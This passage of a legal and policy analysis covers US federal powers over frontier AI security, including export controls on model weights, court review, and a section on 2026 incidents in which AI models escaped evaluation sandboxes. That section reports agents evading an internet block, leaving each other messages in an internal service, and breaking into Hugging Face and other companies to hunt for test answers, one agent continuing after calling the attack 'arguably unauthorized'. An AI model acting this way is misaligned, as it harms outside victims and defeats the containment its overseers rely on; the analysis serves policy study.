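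**A chatbot's answers are closer to ordinary speech** because they are words and pictures that people read and use. A developer could argue that it chooses the values behind those answers during training, much as a social media company chooses the rules for its feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is expression. Justice Barrett wrote separately that an algorithm may simply carry out people's expressive choices, but she doubted this was true when people let an AI system make the choices.

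The government would reply that nobody at the developer chose or even saw a particular answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The developer's customers may have a stronger claim than the developer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad, even though the foreign senders may have had no First Amendment rights.

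An order that cuts Americans off from all of a model's answers therefore raises a more serious speech problem than an order to secure its weights. SL3 doesn't change what a chatbot can say or who can ask it a question. If a court did apply the First Amendment, the government could cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court assumed in that case that a law forcing the app's sale raised a free speech issue, but upheld the law because the government had a strong interest in keeping Americans' data from China. The interest in keeping model weights from foreign spies looks similar.

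The exception is a developer that wants to publish its weights, because it cannot put them online for anyone to download and also meet SL3. The order would therefore forbid publication. That resembles the licence requirement in *Bernstein*, and a court that considered the weights expressive might treat the order as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Commerce could avoid the problem by exempting published weights, but a developer could then escape the security requirement by publishing its weights.

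### Notice, reasons and judicial review

The Administrative Procedure Act, which created the notice-and-comment process, also requires an agency to explain its decision. A company can ask a court to cancel a rule that is unlawful or arbitrary. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because officials had not explained why they didn't require airbags alone. An agency must connect its evidence to its choice and address obvious alternatives.

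Congress exempted the 2018 export statute from most of these requirements, including the provisions on public comment and judicial review. An export statute from 1979 had a similar exemption. The usual justification is that export decisions rely on secret intelligence and affect diplomacy, and may have to take effect before a shipment leaves. A company facing a civil penalty still gets a hearing, and the section on emerging technology still calls for public comment when the government identifies such technologies.

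A company can still argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, but the standard is very demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions that Commerce imposed over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company at a preliminary stage because it had not shown that Commerce violated a clear statutory command. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared this type of claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

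The export statute's exemption from the APA's provision for judicial review could deprive developers of much of what they gained from *Loper Bright*, because the Court based that ruling mainly on that provision. A judge in an export case might ask only whether the agency's reading of the statute is plainly wrong, instead of whether it is the best reading, as in an ordinary case. A developer would reply that the Constitution also gives judges the job of interpreting law, and that the Justices in the tariff case asked only what the statute meant. But the tariff case concerned IEEPA, which has no comparable exemption, so that reply may not be enough.

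The exemption does not remove constitutional rights. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its Oregon wind farms. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic might have made a similar argument in June 2026. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), the government presented its evidence verbally. The argument works better for one company that receives a private order than for an industry subject to a public rule, because the Constitution does not generally require individual hearings before an agency makes a rule.

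A developer could also ignore the rule and challenge it if prosecuted, since a criminal court would have to decide what the statute means. But an executive who lost the challenge could go to prison, so most developers would probably comply.

### The SL3 order in court

The hypothetical order to every frontier developer depends on several premises, and Commerce has a good answer to some of them.

Courts would probably agree with Commerce that the statute covers unpublished model weights, which Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat as technology.

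Commerce would argue that poor security is an export problem because a foreign spy who steals a model's weights sends them abroad, and that Congress can't have meant officials to wait until that happens. It could cite a catch-all provision that lets the department take other actions necessary to carry out the statute. The developer would reply that keeping a file on a server in Virginia is not an export, and that the thief, not the developer, sends it out of the country.

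*Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) is a useful precedent for the developer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials banned many evictions under a power to make rules "necessary" to prevent the spread of disease. The Supreme Court said the power probably covered only measures like those Congress had listed beside it, such as fumigation and pest control, which stop disease directly. A court could similarly limit the export catch-all to measures that help Commerce control actual exports. The developer should win on this point if the court looks for the best reading of the statute.

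Commerce would argue that the order is not too important to rest on an old statute, because only a handful of rich companies would have to comply. If ten developers each spent $100 million a year on SL3, the total would be $1 billion a year, far below the stakes in the tariff case. At $500 million each, however, the total would be $5 billion a year, and the Supreme Court counted "billions of dollars in compliance costs" among the stakes in *West Virginia*.

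The developer's better argument is that Commerce's reading of the statute would give it power far beyond AI. If a risk of theft by foreigners lets Commerce set security standards for model weights, it also lets Commerce set them for jet engine designs, chip blueprints and any other controlled technology that an American company keeps in the United States. Congress would probably have mentioned a power to regulate cybersecurity across so much of the economy. Commerce could say that it was claiming the power only for frontier AI, but its reading of the statute contains no such limit.

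*The order regulates security, not speech.* Commerce should win against a developer that keeps its model weights private, but it might lose against one that wants to publish them.

*Commerce followed the required procedure.* The export statute's exemption from the APA gives the department its biggest advantage. If the APA applied, Commerce would have to explain why it chose a benchmark that RAND itself said was not a compliance regime. Under the export statute, a court might never reach that question.

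The order is probably unlawful on the ordinary reading of the statute, because it treats domestic storage as an export. But a developer challenging the order would have to show more than that if the court applied the standard from *Changji Esquel*. The developer would have a reasonable chance of winning, since storing a file is very different from exporting it, though no court has decided a case like this.

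### The version most likely to survive

Commerce could improve its chances by asking for less or choosing a different power.

| Version | Best legal argument | Main weakness | Effect on the example developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 for every frontier developer, under export law | Little judicial review | Domestic storage is not an export | It must meet SL3 if the order survives |
| SL3 as a condition of receiving scarce chips, under the Defense Production Act | Broad words about conditions | The President must find that chips are scarce, and the scheme is new | None until it needs more chips |
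| SL3 as a condition of export licences for weights | Commerce already puts security conditions in licences | Developers can avoid needing a licence | It must meet SL3 only if foreign staff can access its weights or it sends them abroad |
| Security reports under section 705 | Congress expressly allowed demands for information | It does not require better security | It must answer questions |

Section 705 reports are probably the safest choice legally, but they would not require developers to secure their systems. Of the actual security requirements, a condition on an export licence is the most likely to survive a court challenge, because the developer would be asking permission to do something that Commerce clearly can control. A company that sends model weights to a data centre in Japan, or gives a foreign employee a copy, is exporting technology under rules that the department has applied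 for years.

Commerce should publish a control-list entry that describes which weights it covers, and should exempt weights that the developer has published. It should apply SL3 only to systems that hold exported copies or that foreign employees can access, because requiring developers to secure unrelated copies would bring back the problem of domestic storage. The department should also take public comments and publish its reasons, even though the statute probably doesn't require it to do either for every control. A judge who can see why Commerce chose SL3 is less likely to suspect an abuse of power. Other developers would also know what they had to do, which Just Security says they can't learn from private directives like the one to Anthropic.

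The rule would still not cover a developer that kept its weights in the United States and gave foreign staff no access to them. To cover such a developer, Commerce would have to claim power over domestic storage, the part of the original order a court would be most likely to reject.

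## The 2026 break-ins by AI models and the laws that applied

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had reached the internet and entered other organisations' computers during cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, a developer has a model attack a practice target, with some safeguards off, to measure how well it can hack. The incidents are a good test of federal law because they harmed companies that had nothing to do with the evaluations.

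### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's incident was the most serious, and the company had several warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents working on separate tasks began leaving each other messages in an internal software service in May. By May 26, some agents had bypassed the block on internet access, and a team at the company noticed signs of both problems. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the service, OpenAI took it offline and closed the gaps it had found, then resumed the evaluations two days later.

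The agents found a new way out on July 8. They were looking for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to say that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services, using login details already exposed online.

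Hugging Face detected the attack itself, contacted law enforcement and went public on July 16. OpenAI's security team received its own alert on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed OpenAI's role on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI noticed only after the FBI knew, which is consistent with these dates.

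By July 25, OpenAI had stopped using the internal research model behind most of the attack and had locked away the model's weights. It also paused some training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

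OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stronger isolation for tests and a new rule that staff must pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company admits that it had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

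OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a test environment run by the security assessment firm Irregular had left them connected. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the break-ins. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

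Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further study, it concluded that its models had tended to dismiss good evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed the run with the malicious package and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A properly sealed test environment would have prevented the harm but would not have corrected that behaviour.

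The company paused its cybersecurity evaluations and some higher-risk training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it now blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen. It has also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation.

Irregular was also testing models for Meta and Google. On August 5, Meta disclosed that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular called this the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had already disclosed (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May during another Irregular test (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity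 test gone awry*, 2026).

This sequence somewhat supports voluntary disclosure, since one company's openness led another to find incidents it had missed. Laseter warns in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that badly designed rules could discourage such reports. But the public did not learn about Google's incidents for about four months, and then only because of a newspaper.

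### Did anyone commit a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The Act also punishes people who knowingly send code to cause damage, or who intentionally break in and recklessly cause damage.

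The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have broken this law. But the Act requires intent, and a company normally has intent only through the people who work for it. OpenAI's staff intended the models to attack practice targets in a closed environment. Nothing in the company's reports suggests that anyone there intended them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

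The agents' own reasoning would be difficult to use as proof of intent. One agent wrote in its log that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. If an employee had written that and continued, a prosecutor could use it as evidence against both the employee and the company. But an AI model is not an employee, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that as of August 2026 no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

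Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use the provision on recklessness. OpenAI had turned off safeguards on a model that it was testing for its ability to exploit software, and had left the model an indirect link to the outside world. Under that provision, however, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional.

The precedents they cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused more damage than he intended. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had allegedly damaged a customer's car. Both cases show that someone who deliberately accesses a computer can be liable for damage they did not plan.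 But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to update the cars, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

A prosecutor would have a stronger case if OpenAI's staff had seen the agents inside Hugging Face on July 11 and let the run continue to see how far they could get. The warnings in May and June make the company look careless, but they don't show that anyone wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Anthropic's staff told a model to break into a target, and in one test the fictional target shared its name with a real company. But they intended the model to attack a simulated system, which they had permission to do.

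In section 4 of Executive Order 14409, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order could lead to more investigations, but a president can't remove the intent requirement from a criminal statute.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must first show that someone violated it, and they cannot use it to sue over negligent software design. A negligence claim under state law looks more promising, since the victim would only have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that such harm becomes easier to foresee as incidents become more common.

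A victim may also have reasons not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help after the attack, and OpenAI gave the company special access to its models for cyber defence. Federal law therefore has no reliable penalty for a developer that carelessly lets a model hack someone, although it punishes deliberate hacking severely.

### Who had to be told, and who could stop the tests?

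No federal law clearly required any of the four developers to report these incidents. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* found no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents. CIRCIA's reporting duties had not taken effect because the rule implementing them was not final. The SEC's disclosure rule did not cover OpenAI, which was not publicly traded, and it fits Meta's and Google's incidents poorly because their models entered other companies' systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), state reporting laws arguably did not cover the Hugging Face attack either.

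KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities. The White House's framework for reviewing models included no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios.

Nor could any agency simply have ordered OpenAI to shut its agents down.

| Power | Did it apply to the break-ins? | Could officials have used it to stop the tests? |
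|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Probably not to the developers, without proof of intent | Only through the courts |
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Yes, to demand information | No |
| Export controls | Doubtful, because a break-in is not clearly an export | At most, by restricting foreign access to the models |
| Federal contracts | Only if a contract covered the test systems | An agency could have threatened to stop buying |
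| Federal Trade Commission Act | Possibly, if poor containment was unfair or a company had misled customers | Only with a court injunction or an order at the end of a case |
| CISA's binding directives | No, because they cover only federal agencies | No |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Not to a model that the developer did not plan to release | No |

Even if the review system under Executive Order 14409 had been running, it would probably have missed the research model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that the administration had approved for broad release days earlier. Tests of a model with its public safeguards on are weak evidence of what it will do in a developer's laboratory with those safeguards off.

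In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic because foreigners might misuse its models. When an OpenAI model broke into an American company in July, there was no public sign of a similar order. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop the tests and when to resume them.

Most of the visible federal response came from members of Congress. A bipartisan group of senators cited the attack in an August 3 letter and wrote that the government "cannot be passive", according to the law firm Spencer Fane. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards. House members introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI on August 24, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI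 After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

Until then, the most detailed evidence came from the companies and the investigators they worked with. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and let the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research review its models' behaviour. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks. These reviews are valuable, but they depend on the developer's consent. In *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), Salib, a law professor, says that worse incidents could have happened at OpenAI or elsewhere without the public knowing.

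The break-ins showed that federal law lacked a check as well as a penalty. The lack of a standard is clearest in OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let the evaluation continue, when no federal rule specified when a model's suspicious behaviour required staff to stop a test.

### If a foreign state stole the weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into the example developer's network in March and copies the weights of its best model. The developer discovers the theft in June.

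The thieves have clearly committed a crime under the CFAA, because they meant to break in. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 also punishes the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack, he would expect an eventual indictment or sanctions. Such penalties may deter some attacks, but the thieves would probably stay out of reach, and an indictment would not recover the weights.

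The developer, meanwhile, could legally tell very few people.

| Recipient | Must the developer report the theft? |
|---|---|
| FBI | No, though it can ask for help |
| CISA | Not until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, and then only if the rule covers the developer |
| SEC and investors | Only if its shares trade publicly and the theft is material |
| Commerce Department | Not ordinarily, unless an export licence requires it |
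| Customers | Generally only if the thieves also took their personal data, or a contract promises notice |

A privately owned developer may have no federal duty to tell anyone about the theft of a model if the theft exposes no personal data and none of the developer's contracts or licences requires notice. A hacker stole internal information from OpenAI in 2023, and the company did not report it to the authorities, according to Improve the News' *OpenAI Data Stolen in 2023 Hack*. The hacker did not take model weights, but the episode suggests that a developer may stay silent when it is not required to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft should be reportable even before it causes harm.

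The developer also had no general federal duty to prevent the theft. Even if federal inspectors had found every weakness in February, before the thieves used them, they would have had no security standard for the weights to enforce. The FTC could act only after the theft, and most easily if the developer had misled its customers.

The most important gap is the lack of a required security standard to prevent the theft of model weights. Prompt reporting can limit the damage from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because the victim can change its passwords and the developer can shut down the model. Reporting a theft of weights could help other developers protect themselves, but nobody can make the thief delete the copy.

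Even that duty might not have protected this developer, since a rule requiring SL3 would not be meant to stop a capable state's top-priority operations. If Congress wanted to penalise developers that lose their model weights, it would have to specify the required precautions, because a determined intelligence service could still steal the weights of a careful company.

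## The argument over mandatory security requirements

Federal law leaves the example developer free to decide how well it protects its weights. The case for a mandate that would end that freedom has four premises:

1. A security failure at a developer harms many people outside the company.
2. Developers protect themselves less than the public interest requires.
3. The government can define and check a standard that improves matters.
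4. A mandate does this better than voluntary commitments, contracts or liability.

Support for binding rules grew quickly in 2026. On September 16, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to require independent audits and to have the government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.

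Two leading developers also want binding rules. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to protect their weights and submit their most powerful models to outside testing, and the government could block a dangerous release. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

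The Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, is among the most prominent opponents of a new regulator.

### Harm to people outside the company

The attack on Hugging Face showed that one developer's failure can hurt another company. Theft of a model's weights could hurt far more people, because the thief could use the model against hospitals or banks without the developer's knowledge.

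The best objection to a security mandate is that attackers may soon have similar models anyway. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three. Around the time of the June export order, two Chinese developers released strong models that anyone could download. Krikorian was criticising that order, but the same point applies to a security mandate, because guarding a model protects the public much less if criminals can download a comparable one for free.

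The reply is that even a short lead can matter. Krikorian doesn't claim that the downloadable models had matched Mythos, and he accepts that a restriction can provide "friction and time". Defenders need that time to fix flaws. By late May, only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed in open-source projects had patches. Most of the flaws did not offer a ready way to attack, but someone with a stolen copy of Mythos could have looked for the ones that did.

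This premise therefore holds for models well ahead of those the public can download, and weakens as the gap closes. Testers can measure the gap by giving both kinds of model the same tasks. A mandate would need a threshold that rises as public models improve, or it would eventually protect secrets that no longer matter.

*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, raises a different objection, that AI is most dangerous "where people actually use it" and policy should therefore concentrate on hardening and monitoring deployed systems. That would help with hidden instructions in emails and abuse of a developer's own service, but it would do little about a thief who runs a stolen model on private servers.

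### Developers' own incentives

Model weights are expensive to train, so developers already have a strong commercial reason to guard them. Opponents of a mandate can reasonably question whether an official would care more about the weights than their owner does.

A developer bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion. A security upgrade that cuts the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points is worth $100 million a year to the developer, but $500 million a year to society as a whole. If the upgrade costs $300 million a year, the developer has no commercial reason to buy it, even though the public would gain.

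The gap between private and public losses may be widest when a foreign intelligence service steals a model. The developer might lose very few customers if the service quietly used the model for hacking without selling a competing chatbot. Competition also discourages strict isolation, because it slows a company's own researchers while its rivals carry on as before.

The evidence that developers underinvest in security is weaker than the theoretical argument. The signers of the 2023 commitments disclosed little about how they protected model weights, and OpenAI let its evaluations continue in June 2026 despite a warning. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". However, OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their security after the summer's break-ins without a federal order, though by then their models had already harmed outsiders.

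These arguments don't establish how well frontier model weights are protected now, or how much more protection would be worth paying for. Both are factual questions, but the companies hold most of the data and have reasons to keep it private. Requiring them to report on their security would provide some of that data.

### Can the government write a useful standard?

Amodei concedes to opponents that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it has become hard to control.

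Drawing on his company's experience, Amodei argues that a rigid list of safety requirements is very likely to make companies put 95% of their compliance effort into things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy when that happens, but changing a statute is much harder. For that reason he had mixed feelings about a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks and favoured transparency laws instead. He now thinks the dangers have become clear enough to justify binding rules.

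That reply is more convincing for protecting model weights than for testing whether a model might escape human control, because those tests are much less settled. Limits on who can copy the weights will probably still make sense when the next model arrives, since methods of theft change more slowly than model capabilities. A rule could also stay useful for longer if it specified which attackers a developer must be able to stop and let the developer choose the defences. But the agency would then need staff who could tell whether an unusual defence worked.

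### Who would check?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, is the obvious candidate to supply the expertise. By October, its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting the government's preferred term for the technology. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office's work in terms of voluntary standards and agreements.

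The center is capable but very small. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, War on the Rocks, 2026) reported roughly 30 staff in July and more than 40 completed evaluations. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding.

Several groups have estimated how much funding the center needs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated the cost of minimal and full versions of the tasks the administration had already given the center. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimated the cost of a larger center with its own high-security computing facilities. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes the administration's plans for fiscal 2027.

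| Funding for the center | Amount per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | IFP |
| Fiscal 2026 funding including a technology loan | About $15 million | IFP |
| House ceiling on new authorisations, July 2026 | $20 million | Transformer |
| Administration's plan for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | NIST |
| Minimal version of its assigned work | $26 million | IFP |
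| All its assigned work | $84 million | IFP |
| Larger center | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Federation of American Scientists |

IFP's estimates cover evaluating models, writing standards and advising the government, but not inspecting developers' security, so a mandate would cost more. IFP puts the cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so 20 inspectors would add about $7 million a year, not counting equipment. That is small for the federal government but large for an office with a $10 million appropriation.

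The center is short of leadership as well as money. The White House removed one director in April, four days after he started, and his successor resigned within months. The center still had no permanent leader as of early November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

Hardly anyone in the debate defends the center's present size. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science adviser, told Congress in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, says the government is "dangerously behind on AI" and calls on Congress to raise the center's funding.

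The harder disagreement is over whether to wait for that capacity. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build up the center before making its evaluations compulsory. If the center missed a deadline, the developer could release its model without penalty. This would keep a staff shortage from blocking releases, but it would let a future Congress disable the requirement by cutting the center's budget. Amodei would allow private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects. The government would then need fewer experts of its own, but still enough to notice when an evaluator was too lenient with a client.

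A duty to protect model weights depends less on timely inspections than a system of approvals does, because the developer would have to meet the standard from the day it took effect and could keep working while it waited for an inspector.

### Why not rely on contracts or lawsuits?

In its letter, the coalition dismisses voluntary commitments because they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Government contracts are similarly limited because a developer can decline them.

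Liability is a more serious alternative. If the developer in the earlier example had to pay for the $8 billion of harm to others, it would buy the $300 million upgrade without any official choosing the technology. Liability would also avoid a fixed list of requirements that might soon be out of date.

If weights are stolen, however, a victim suing the developer would have to show that the attacker used that model, which a competent thief would hide. The damage might also exceed what the developer could pay. Liability works better for containment failures. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, records connected OpenAI's agents to the systems they had entered. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for protecting weights than for harms that courts can readily trace to a developer.

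### Delay and competition with China

David Sacks says a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He wrote in a post that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He added that China would not accept the same constraints.

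China already requires public AI services to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before release, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This shows that an AI industry can grow quickly under a review system, but not that the review is as demanding as the one Amodei proposes or that Chinese developers guard their weights well. Graylin and Rosenwasser also accept that heavy-handed rules can slow a field down.

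Rasser argues that a 30-day review would add little delay because it would run largely alongside the testing that developers already do. He compares that predictable delay with the unpredictable disruption of the June shutdown. The comparison is reasonable for a developer that fears another shutdown, but a rival that expects never to face one would consider only the 30-day review.

Sacks's objection is much weaker against a duty to protect weights, because that duty doesn't require a developer to wait for permission before a release. Theft would also be one of the fastest ways for a Chinese developer to catch up, so competition with China is a reason to secure weights as well as to avoid delay. Still, researchers who work with the weights every day may work more slowly on an isolated network. A developer could measure that slowdown, but how much of an American lead to give up for a lower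 risk of theft is a matter of values.

### Fixed costs and large companies

A security programme costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. A programme costing $100 million a year would take about 0.15% of that revenue, but half the revenue of a company that earned $200 million a year.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", using fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei replies that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. OpenAI would also limit the duties to a few well-funded laboratories.

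These exemptions solve most of the cost problem, but they create a security problem because a small company could train or acquire a dangerous model. This becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover that company, but small companies would again face the cost of complying. Congress could subsidize part of that cost, which would protect competition at taxpayers' expense.

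The accusation of capture is strongest for openly published models, because a developer can't both keep its weights secret and publish them. OpenAI's blueprint would require protection only for "unreleased model weights", which leaves developers free to publish. But a company could then break the law by letting a thief copy a file that it could lawfully have published the next day. The rule makes sense only if someone has decided that publishing the file is safe, or if Congress values open models enough to accept the risk.

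### The power to stop a release

Both supporters and opponents of a stronger federal role cite the June 2026 export order against Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees it as a warning about executive power, arguing that such orders are now "a standing policy tool" that any administration can use against a company it finds inconvenient. It notes that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which the government imposed no similar controls, and that Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

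Rasser draws the opposite lesson. He argues that refusing to create a formal power did not protect Anthropic, because the government used informal power to stop two models without a proper process. He would put the burden of proof on the government. For an urgent threat, an independent agency would have 72 hours to do a first review and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency issued a written finding within 30 days, and a court could review it.

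Krikorian also wants a published threshold, written reasons and a way to contest the decision. He argues that "the switch" needed governing, rather than the model.

However, a new process would leave the old powers in place, so unless Congress also limited the use of export controls on models, a President who disliked the agency's answer could send another letter. The agency also might not be independent. Transformer links the director's removal in April partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to White House officials.

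Some people think a closer connection to the President could bring the center more money and influence, according to the Associated Press. But it would also make the center's findings less credible in a dispute with a company the President dislikes. Rasser accepts that the present center is too exposed to politics and proposes fixed, staggered terms for its leaders. Those terms would help only as far as the courts let Congress restrict the President's power to fire the leaders.

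The two developers disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. Amodei would allow it, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that speeds up those dangers, and with protections against political favouritism. OpenAI would have the center evaluate models and recommend changes, but leave the decision to the developer. OpenAI's version leaves less room for political abuse but offers less protection from a reckless company.

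The government could regulate the security of model weights without having power over model releases. It could publish a standard, inspect every covered developer on the same schedule and ask a court to fine those that fell short. Officials could still be lenient with companies they favoured, but they would find it harder to single out a company for punishment without a reason that a judge could examine.

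### Whom to trust with the power

Better evidence would not settle the whole argument, because the two sides differ partly in their predictions of how people will behave and partly in their views of which abuse of power would be worse. Sacks holds that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and would accept more risk from widely available models to avoid giving a few companies and officials control. The coalition's signers worry more about companies that write their own rules, while R Street worries more about an administration that acts without rules. Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI.

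People also disagree about whether to regulate while the facts are uncertain. Those who think the government should prove a problem exists before it regulates can point out that no frontier developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its model weights. Those more concerned about irreversible harm would answer that a rule adopted after the first confirmed theft would come too late to protect the stolen model. They would consider an unnecessary security rule the smaller mistake because Congress can repeal it.

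## Proposals for disclosure, audits and incident reporting

Congress could require developers to follow a security plan without first defining good security. Under one family of proposals, each developer would write and publish its own plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the government. Some versions also require an outside audit. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the main federal bill copies much of their wording.

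### What the three states require

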